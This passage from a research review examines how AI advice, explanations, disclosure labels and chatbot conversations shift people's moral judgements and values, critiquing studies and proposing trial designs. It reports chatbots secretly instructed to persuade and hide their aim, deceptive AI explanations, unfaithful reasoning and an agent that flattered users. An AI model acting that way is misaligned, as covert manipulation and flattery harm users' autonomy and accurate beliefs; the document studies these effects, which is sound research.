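The technical account could help her discount the advice. The reasons are about Bristol, so they mostly strengthen the case for going, and she already knew the information on the label.

### Moral advice with reasons

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether reasons make moral advice more influential. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, most of them variations on the runaway trolley problem. A control group answered alone. Another 41 people joined a video call with six others who secretly worked for the researchers and gave scripted answers. Another 41 heard the answers from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system, and 42 heard the voice give the answers with a sentence or two of moral philosophy. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what most people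 consider right.

Participants rated each act from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 5 ("absolutely necessary"). The researchers calculated how far each person's ratings were, on average, from a "predicted" answer, and treated a smaller distance as more conformity:

| Source of the answers | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 |

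On this measure, the group that faced a human majority conformed most, but the difference between it and the group that heard the AI's reasons was not statistically significant. Both groups conformed significantly more than the group that heard the AI's answers without reasons.

This measure has a serious problem. The paper says the predicted answers came from the control group, whose members had heard nobody else's opinion. If so, a small distance would mean that people had resisted the influence, and the ranking would be reversed. The researchers may have meant the scripted answers, which they wrote to oppose the control group's, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

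Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons had changed people's minds, while the human majority had mostly changed what people said aloud. But spoken and written answers matched most often in the group whose AI gave no reasons, and the researchers themselves say that this group mostly kept to its own opinions. Matching answers therefore show that people meant what they said, but not that they had changed their minds.

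The interviews, which the researchers offer only as illustrations, are more informative about whether people noticed the influence. People in the human group described pressure and a fear of being judged. Those who heard the AI's answers without reasons dismissed it as soulless or badly trained, while those who heard reasons tended to see it as well informed about ethics. One of them said the AI had made the issue clearer and admitted to getting "something of a hint", but still felt the decision had been theirs alone.

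A larger experiment found that giving reasons made no difference to ChatGPT's influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, returned to the dilemma about pushing a stranger off a bridge and removed the argument from some of ChatGPT's answers, leaving only the recommendation. With the argument, 70% of people approved of pushing when the answer recommended it and 27% when the answer advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%.

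This result deserves more weight because it comes from 1,269 people and an easily interpreted measure, although it covers only one dilemma. Perhaps an AI has more need to give reasons when it contradicts ordinary morality a dozen times in a row than when it gives a single piece of advice. Neither experiment shows any sign that hearing the reasons helped people see or resist the influence.

### False explanations

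Reasons can also make a false answer more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 Americans to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing a verdict from GPT-3. Some people saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw a reason. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

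For news headlines, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a false explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a false explanation.

False explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison is less convincing, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4.5 can't raise that rating much when an honest explanation confirms it. The trivia questions also need some caution, because one of the paper's examples treats it as true that an aeroplane's black box is black and classes the correct explanation, that it is bright orange, as deceptive. The headline results come from a separate set of statements.

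People believed false headlines less when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict, even if the explanation itself was true. Readers can check this logic from the text alone, but they can't tell from the text whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer. They would have to compare the explanation with the model's computation, which they never see, and a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. So they judge the explanation by how sensible it sounds, much as they judged the advice.

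*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows that people are poor judges of whether an explanation reveals how a model reached its answer. Participants saw DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult science and maths problems. Some also saw R1's reasoning, and others saw a defence of the answer that a different model had written afterwards. The defence had no connection with how R1 had reached its answer, but people said it helped them understand R1's process in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning.

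Krügel and colleagues suspect that people may also persuade themselves that advice is plausible. Those who followed the reasoned advice rated its plausibility 4.31 out of 6 when they thought it came from ChatGPT, but 3.79 when they thought the same advice came from a moral advisor. They also rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the advisor's. They may have needed to believe that ChatGPT's argument was good because they had followed a source they didn't much respect.

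### Overreliance on explained answers

People over-rely on AI when they accept its incorrect advice. Developers had hoped that explanations would prevent this by exposing bad reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three datasets with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

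Later results are more mixed. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The last column below is the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers, which would be zero if they couldn't tell them apart:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
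| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| A defence of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their figures, the full reasoning did just as well, measured by the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The two-sided explanation led people to accept the fewest wrong answers, which matters more when mistakes do serious harm. With only 25 people in each group, even the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

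*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a more technical kind of explanation, using a system that combined several types of input to give advice about cars. Showing people what the system had concluded from each type made them follow its advice more, whether or not it was correct, and did not make them significantly better at overruling its mistakes. The paper suggests that people learned how the system reached its advice but gained no new evidence about the car.

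The nurse would have a similar problem with a list of active features. Even if the list were accurate, she could not tell from "enthusiasm: 0.8" whether Bristol was a good idea. She would need to know what the advice would have been if she had sounded less enthusiastic.

### Labels and warnings

Labels that identify a message as AI-written are much simpler than explanations, and lawmakers favor them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans saw an AI-written message about a policy. The message was labeled as the work of an AI model or a human expert, or had no label. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Nearly 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, but support rose about as much in that group as among people who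 saw no label (difference 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Older people were a partial exception, as they responded less to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

Some earlier experiments had results that seem to conflict with this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-generated. But people can give an argument a low rating and still move towards its conclusion, so studies that measure opinions before and after are better evidence.

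The AI Act's rule that chatbot users must know they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice on 1,500 UK adults, who each discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points without the notice and 13.1 points with it. The notice gave people little new information, since at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

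A third group saw a card that also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its aim. This cut the shift to 6.3 points. Afterwards, they were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, though they may partly have been repeating what the card told them. They also reported arguing back more in their heads.

Putting people on guard may reduce a model's influence even without details about that model. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave people a short, general warning that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which side the model would take made no significant difference.

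When people wrote with a slanted autocomplete, their opinions shifted just as much with a warning as without one. Perhaps people find it easier to argue with a chatbot's sentence than with one they have just written themselves. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants recognised that an AI was personalising its arguments and acknowledged its influence, but they still moved towards its advice.

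Warnings can also make people less receptive to accurate information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that short messages portraying ChatGPT as biased against people's own party made it less persuasive. The model had been instructed to be truthful and was arguing against false beliefs, so the messages left people with less accurate beliefs than they would otherwise have had.

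Disclosing the assistant's instructions would do little for the nurse, because nobody told it to favour Bristol. The disclosure could even falsely reassure her. The career-reflection agent flattered its users despite its instructions, so an accurate card quoting those instructions would still have misled them.

### When explanations helped

Explanations have helped when they made an answer easy to check. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. When the task was hard to do alone, they used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI. When the explanations were harder to understand, they used them less and accepted more wrong answers. A larger bonus for correct work also reduced overreliance. People who accept a bad answer may therefore have decided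 that checking it isn't worth the effort.

An explanation can help by making an AI's answer easier to check. Finding the way out of a maze may take several minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can see within seconds whether the line crosses a wall. The drawing is useful even if it doesn't reflect how the AI found the route, because the user only has to check the route itself.

Sources can also help users catch false claims without revealing what an answer leaves out. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources they could verify made them rely less on incorrect ones. If the assistant said that rents were lower in Bristol than in Leeds, a link to current listings would let the nurse discover the error, but the listings would not show her that the assistant had left out her parents.

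*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) comes closer to explaining influence itself. Its interface highlighted a chatbot's manipulative tactics, which significantly reduced how far users' beliefs shifted. Users rated the advice as more biased, but their willingness to rely on it changed less than their opinion of the chatbot did.

### A protective explanation

An explanation would protect the nurse only if it showed her how the advice depended on something that shouldn't matter. The assistant's software could send the model her message again with the same facts in a reluctant tone, and show her both replies. If one reply was "go" and the other was "stay", she would see that her tone had affected the advice. The software should actually run the model again instead of asking it what it would have said, because the model's description may be wrong. She would not need to understand any activations,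 but somebody would have to guess that tone was worth varying.

The explanation should also include the best case for staying, with sources she can check, and any instructions or commercial aims behind the advice. It could remind her what she thought before she asked. *First Impressions* (2026) supports this, as it found that AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them that way. The paper suggests showing users afterwards which source had influenced them.

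To test such an explanation, researchers would need to compare its effects on slanted and sound advice. They could instruct one version of an assistant to leave out the best reasons for staying and another to include them, then randomly decide who also gets the explanation. If $S$ is the average shift in opinion that slanted advice causes and $G$ is the shift that sound advice causes, the explanation's selective protection is

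$$(S_{\text{without}} - S_{\text{with}}) - (G_{\text{without}} - G_{\text{with}})$$

Suppose slanted advice and sound advice each move people by 10 points when there is no explanation. A warning that halves both shifts has a selective protection of 0, because it makes people equally suspicious of both. An explanation that cuts the shift from slanted advice to 5 points and the shift from sound advice to 9 has a selective protection of 4.

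Researchers would need about 1,230 people in each of the four groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a score of 4, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. They would need only about 440 per group if they adjusted for earlier opinions that correlated with the later ones at 0.8.

Researchers should add a group of participants who see a fake second reply, written to make the assistant look consistent when it isn't. If the fake reply reassured them, a dishonest developer could use the same display to hide the assistant's influence, and an independent auditor would have to rerun the model to check that the replies were real.

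## Whether lasting change can be attributed to AI in ordinary use

A conversation with an AI assistant might change, for an evening or for years, how the nurse in Leeds weighs pay against family. The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on which is more likely. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that five-minute conversations shifted moral judgements for at least two weeks. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports that conversations of up to ten minutes shifted people's value priorities, but that the shift was gone by the next task, in a session that typically took half an hour.

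### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng and colleagues recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants completed a follow-up in which they rated all eight acts once more.

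The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5:

| Condition | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both groups of ratings moved the way the chatbot wanted. But extreme ratings also tend to move this way by themselves, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Someone who rates an act 8 may always think it deserves an 8, or she may usually think it deserves a 7 and be in a bad mood today. If researchers ask again later, high ratings therefore tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. When $m$ is the average rating, $x$ is the first rating and $r$ is the correlation between first and later ratings, the expected later rating is

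$$m + r(x - m)$$

Suppose the correlation between ratings two weeks apart is 0.65, which is only a guess. With an average of 5.58, a first rating of 7.48 would fall to about 6.81 without any persuasion, which matches the result in the leniency condition. Regression to the mean would also explain just over half of the rise in the strictness condition. If the correlation were higher, regression would explain less of the change, and more of it could be attributed to the chatbot.

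The average for the neutral chats can't rule this out, because it mixes high ratings that might fall with low ones that might rise. Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral-chat ratings at 5 and compared high ratings with high and low with low. Right after the conversation, only the ratings the chatbot had argued about had changed significantly, in both directions, which is good evidence of an immediate effect.

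The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while those that the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. It could equally mean that the chatbot only brought forward a drop that would have happened anyway. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the whole change from the first rating to the third with the change in neutral-chat ratings that started equally high. They did not make this comparison in their check, which covered the two intervals separately.

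Talking about the scene may also have made people more moderate, whichever side the chatbot took. The neutral condition doesn't rule this out, because people in it spent the five minutes talking about something else. The researchers could have tested this by choosing the chatbot's side at random for everyone, but they did so only when the first rating was exactly 5.

### Effect sizes and awareness

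The paper's abstract also claims that the effect grew over the two weeks. It bases this on Cohen's d, which measures the effect in standard deviations. The paper reports a d for strictness of 1.576 right after the conversation and 2.269 at the follow-up.

These figures don't fit the paper's significance tests. For a change within the same people, the test statistic is roughly d times the square root of the number of people. With 26 people, a d of 2.269 would give a statistic of about 11.6 and a p-value far smaller than the 0.008 the paper reports. The numbers do fit if the values printed as d are standard deviations. The first rise of 1.25 points, divided by 1.576, then gives a d of 0.79, and the two-week rise of 1.48, divided by 2.269, gives 0.65. Both results match the reported p-values. On this reading, the standardised effect shrank slightly.

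The overall measure, which combines both directions, has a similar problem. Its printed effect sizes rise from 0.18 to 0.41, but those implied by the test statistics fall from 0.49 to 0.31. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference between ratings straight after the conversations and at the follow-up.

They also conclude that participants were largely unaware of the influence, because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot while knowing that it is arguing with them, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether it had tried to change their minds. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, seven ratings of the AI, including likeability and trust, together explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far people's priorities shifted, which was not statistically significant.

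Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured judgements of eight particular acts, not values. Even closely related judgements did not reliably change with them. Participants also rated how much punishment the person who committed each act deserved, and the overall effect on these ratings had disappeared by the follow-up.

### Value priorities one task later

The experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* comes closer to ordinary use, because nobody had told the AI to change anyone's mind. Rahman, Sadek and Desai asked 200 American adults to write advice for three people facing real dilemmas between personal interests and commitments to others. One, much like the nurse, had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner preferred to live.

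After each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people with different aims and rated their similarity to each person from 1 to 6. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how much weight participants gave to personal aims, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and caring for others.

Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written account of the considerations. The effect of each model at stage $p$ is the change in its group since the first stage, minus the change in the reading group:

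$$(\mu_{\text{chat},p} - \mu_{\text{chat},1}) - (\mu_{\text{read},p} - \mu_{\text{read},1})$$

Straight after the conversation, the shift in average scores towards personal aims was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. It came mainly from people giving more weight to achievement and status, and they did not report caring much less about others. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

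About a third of the fall in these differences came from the reading group, which was slowly moving towards personal aims too, so the fall doesn't only reflect people returning to their earlier priorities. The groups were also small. The published results imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points for each model, so the experiment could easily have missed a lasting effect half as large as the initial one.

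The two experiments can be reconciled because they measured different things. Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for a particular verdict, and participants later gave a verdict on the same act. They may have remembered an argument about the manager, or their own second rating. Rahman and colleagues asked about general aims after a new dilemma and never returned to the one participants had discussed, so the shift may have faded with time or been tied to the original dilemma. If it was tied to the dilemma, the nurse's priorities might shift when she talked to an assistant about Bristol, return to normal when she thought about a friend's divorce, and shift again when she next thought about Bristol.

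A temporary change could still have lasting consequences if the nurse accepted the job before the change faded. Neither experiment covers repeated use. A hundred such changes over a year might add up to a lasting one, or people might get used to the assistant and stop being affected by it.

### Signs of influence in real conversations

Researchers can study conversations that people have already had instead of arranging new ones. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service.

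The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. They could rarely tell from a conversation what someone's values were beforehand, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each problem, on a scale from none to severe. For value judgements, the potential is mild if someone occasionally asks for the AI's opinion about values and severe if she systematically leaves moral judgements to it. They also looked for signs that a problem had actually occurred, such as a user saying that she regretted sending a message the AI had written.

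| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe potential for distorted actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% |
| Signs of actually distorted value judgements | None detected |

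The rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The shares in the table measure the potential for harm, not how many people Claude has harmed. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the power doctors have over their patients, who depend on them for both information and treatment. Most doctors use this power well.

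Finding no distorted value judgements is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Suppose the nurse asked whether she was a bad daughter for leaving and was content with the assistant's answer. Her log would contain no sign of distortion, even if she had abandoned a conviction she had held for 20 years.

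The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, which suggests the new models were not the whole cause. People were also discussing risky subjects more often, but this explains only part of the trend, because the share rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

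Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, and to those with signs that they had adopted false beliefs. They approved much less often of conversations with signs of distorted value judgements or actions, and these signs often included regret. So approval is a poor safeguard against influence that people haven't recognised.

Anthropic was studying its own product and has an interest in low rates, although several of the results are unflattering. Two of the four authors worked there, and Claude models did the classification. More than 95% of the classifications in a test set were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that always output "mild" would meet it for every human rating except "severe". The researchers published their classification instructions, so other companies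 could repeat the analysis, but outsiders can't check these figures.

A single conversation can't show whether a change lasted, and even a user's complete history would not show how she would have changed without Claude.

### Comparison groups over months and years

Researchers who follow people for longer need a comparison group, because people change over time even without AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers point out that holidays or the time of year might explain both changes.

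*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a one-week experiment in which loneliness fell by an estimated 0.92 points a day among people who talked to a chatbot, but by 1.42 points a day in the control group. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the whole fall. The comparison did show a short-term benefit. On four of the seven days, people were significantly less lonely after talking to the chatbot than the control group was.

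These studies measured loneliness and social life, but a trial of values would have the same problem. Over any two years, some nurses have children, lose a parent or get promoted, and any of these events could change how they rank work and family.

A suitable comparison group also becomes harder to find as more people use AI. Those who still avoid it after several years may be unusually sceptical or have little need for advice. The heaviest users are unusual in other ways. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion chatbot users, reported that heavier users had smaller social networks. Chatbots may have been replacing their friends, or people with few friends may have turned to chatbots. It would be just as hard to tell why a nurse asks more career questions over time.

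When AI's influence spreads from users to colleagues who have never used it, comparing the two groups makes its effect look smaller than it is. A five-year study would also cover many versions of an AI assistant, so a difference at the end could come from any of them or from the order in which people used them.

### The spread of chatbot vocabulary

Researchers can sometimes attribute a change to AI even when nearly everyone has been exposed to it. Yakura and colleagues did this for people's spoken vocabulary in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024). They looked for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", in podcasts and then in 360,445 talks on the YouTube channels of research institutions.

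They could not find a similar group of speakers untouched by ChatGPT, so they compared *words* instead:

1. They combined other words into a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture whose frequency had closely followed that of "delve" before the release of ChatGPT.
2. They used this mixture to predict how often speakers would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had not appeared.
3. They compared the prediction with what speakers actually said.
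4. They repeated the procedure for the other words, to see how often a gap that large appears by chance.

In the academic talks, "delve" rose well above its predicted frequency, and the test against the other words gave a p-value of 0.010. "Comprehend", "boast" and "swift" also became more common after the release.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how people speak, but not of how it did so. Some speakers may have read from a script that ChatGPT had helped to write. Others may have picked up "delve" from colleagues. A researcher who says "delve" instead of "look into" has also not necessarily changed her views.

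The method would be harder to use for values. Researchers could test a specific prediction, such as the shift towards achievement in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, by checking whether national surveys depart from earlier trends in the same way. But they would struggle to find suitable controls because value priorities are relative. If people give more weight to achievement, they must give less to something else, so any other value used as a control might have changed too. By contrast, "delve" can become more common without making "table" rarer. Surveys also take place much less often than people post videos, and a recession could change how much people value achievement without affecting how often they say "delve".

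### Feedback loops and lock-in

Developers train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. If earlier models have already influenced those people, a feedback loop forms. Laboratory experiments have shown that an AI system can exaggerate a small human bias and pass it on to new people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* whether a similar process could lock in the opinions of a whole population.

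In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person regularly makes an imperfect observation and reports their overall belief to an AI, which combines the reports and tells everyone the result. People treat the result as new evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier, so they become more confident than they should be.

Whether this leads to lasting error depends on three numbers. There are $N - 1$ people and one AI, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. The group settles on a false answer if

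$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is roughly how much of the group's old confidence returns after one pass through the AI. If it is 0.5, only half returns each time, and new observations soon outweigh it. If it is 1.5, the old confidence grows by half on every pass while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so chance errors in the first few observations outweigh everything people see later. With 100 people, the group reaches the threshold when both weights are only 0.1.

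Whether this makes lock-in almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users depends on how the AI combines their beliefs. If it averages them, giving each person a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the condition becomes $\lambda_2 > 1$, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves, however many users it had. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. Their model also assumes that people never talk to one another and that there is a correct answer, but there may be no correct answer to how much a nurse should value living near her parents.

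They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played members of the public and another copy played an expert. The expert's only information came from the other copies. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one extreme. This shows how such a loop can work, but real people may be less compliant than a model instructed to trust an expert.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had over a year on a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages and checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

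It did so at all three switches the researchers could study, on their main measure of diversity. Other measures gave mixed results for one switch. Over the whole year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a fall after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

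These results are only weak evidence of a feedback loop, and Qiu and colleagues call them preliminary. A new version differs from the old one in more than its training data. If it is better at certain tasks, people may use it more for those tasks and less for others, which would also reduce the variety of their messages. The variety of people's questions is also a poor measure of the variety of their values. Values can change without becoming less varied. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's values shifted in the same direction, but the researchers did not find that their rankings of values became more alike.

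Some evidence also weighs against a strong feedback loop through users' approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to get it to make people's judgements for them. Users liked conversations in which this happened, but choosing the replies that this preference model scored highest made the behaviour neither much more nor much less common.

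### A trial over two years

A convincing study would have to measure values over years of ordinary use, and its comparison group couldn't just be people who avoid AI. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials of their own chatbots, or that outside researchers could alter a chatbot's answers with a browser extension.

Researchers would recruit hospitals and randomly assign each one to one of three groups. In the first group, they would offer every nurse a free AI assistant and some training in using it for everyday decisions. In the second, they would make this offer to a random half of the nurses, and in the third, to none. All nurses could still use other AI systems, since forbidding this for two years would be unrealistic.

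The offer would therefore change how *much* people used AI, and researchers could estimate the effect of regular use from the first and third groups:

$$\frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{offer}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no offer}}}{\bar{U}_{\text{offer}} - \bar{U}_{\text{no offer}}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average weight that nurses give to personal aims, and $\bar{U}$ is the share who regularly use an assistant for personal decisions. Suppose the offer raises regular use from 40% to 70% and the average weight by 0.03 points. If the whole difference comes from the extra 30% of nurses, regular use has shifted the weight they give to personal aims by an average of 0.1 points.

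That calculation assumes the offer affects only people who start using an assistant because of it. The second group of hospitals would test this. If nurses there who had not received the offer also changed, compared with nurses in the third group, the influence had probably spread between colleagues. The researchers would then report the effect on whole hospitals instead of dividing it among the new users. They would need many hospitals, because people who work together tend to resemble one another and so provide less independent evidence.

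The nurses would answer questions about their values before the trial and every few months during it, on dates unrelated to their latest conversation. Otherwise, the researchers might mistake a shift that lasts half an hour for a permanent one. They would also ask about particular acts, such as moving away from an ill parent, in case the nurses had come to mean something different by "caring for my family". The researchers would check records of job changes and moves to see whether the nurses' decisions had changed along with their answers.

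With the developer's help, the researchers could also randomly assign different versions of the assistant. One version might present personal considerations first and another social ones, regardless of the nurse's initial priorities. Regression to the mean would then affect both groups equally. The assistant would otherwise receive its normal updates, because the assistants people use keep changing.

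To test for a feedback loop, the developer could train one model partly on conversations from the group of hospitals using it, and train another on the same amount of data from before the trial. It would update both models on the same randomly chosen dates. If opinions narrowed after updates only in the first group, a feedback loop would be a much better explanation than it is for the WildChat results.

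All the versions would have to be safe enough for the company to release anyway, and the nurses would have to agree to take part knowing that the trial was about their values. Knowing this might make some nurses more watchful, but it would do so in every group. The trial also couldn't remove AI from the lives of nurses in the third group, whose friends, managers and patients would still use it. The researchers would therefore be measuring the effect of additional exposure to AI rather than of any exposure.
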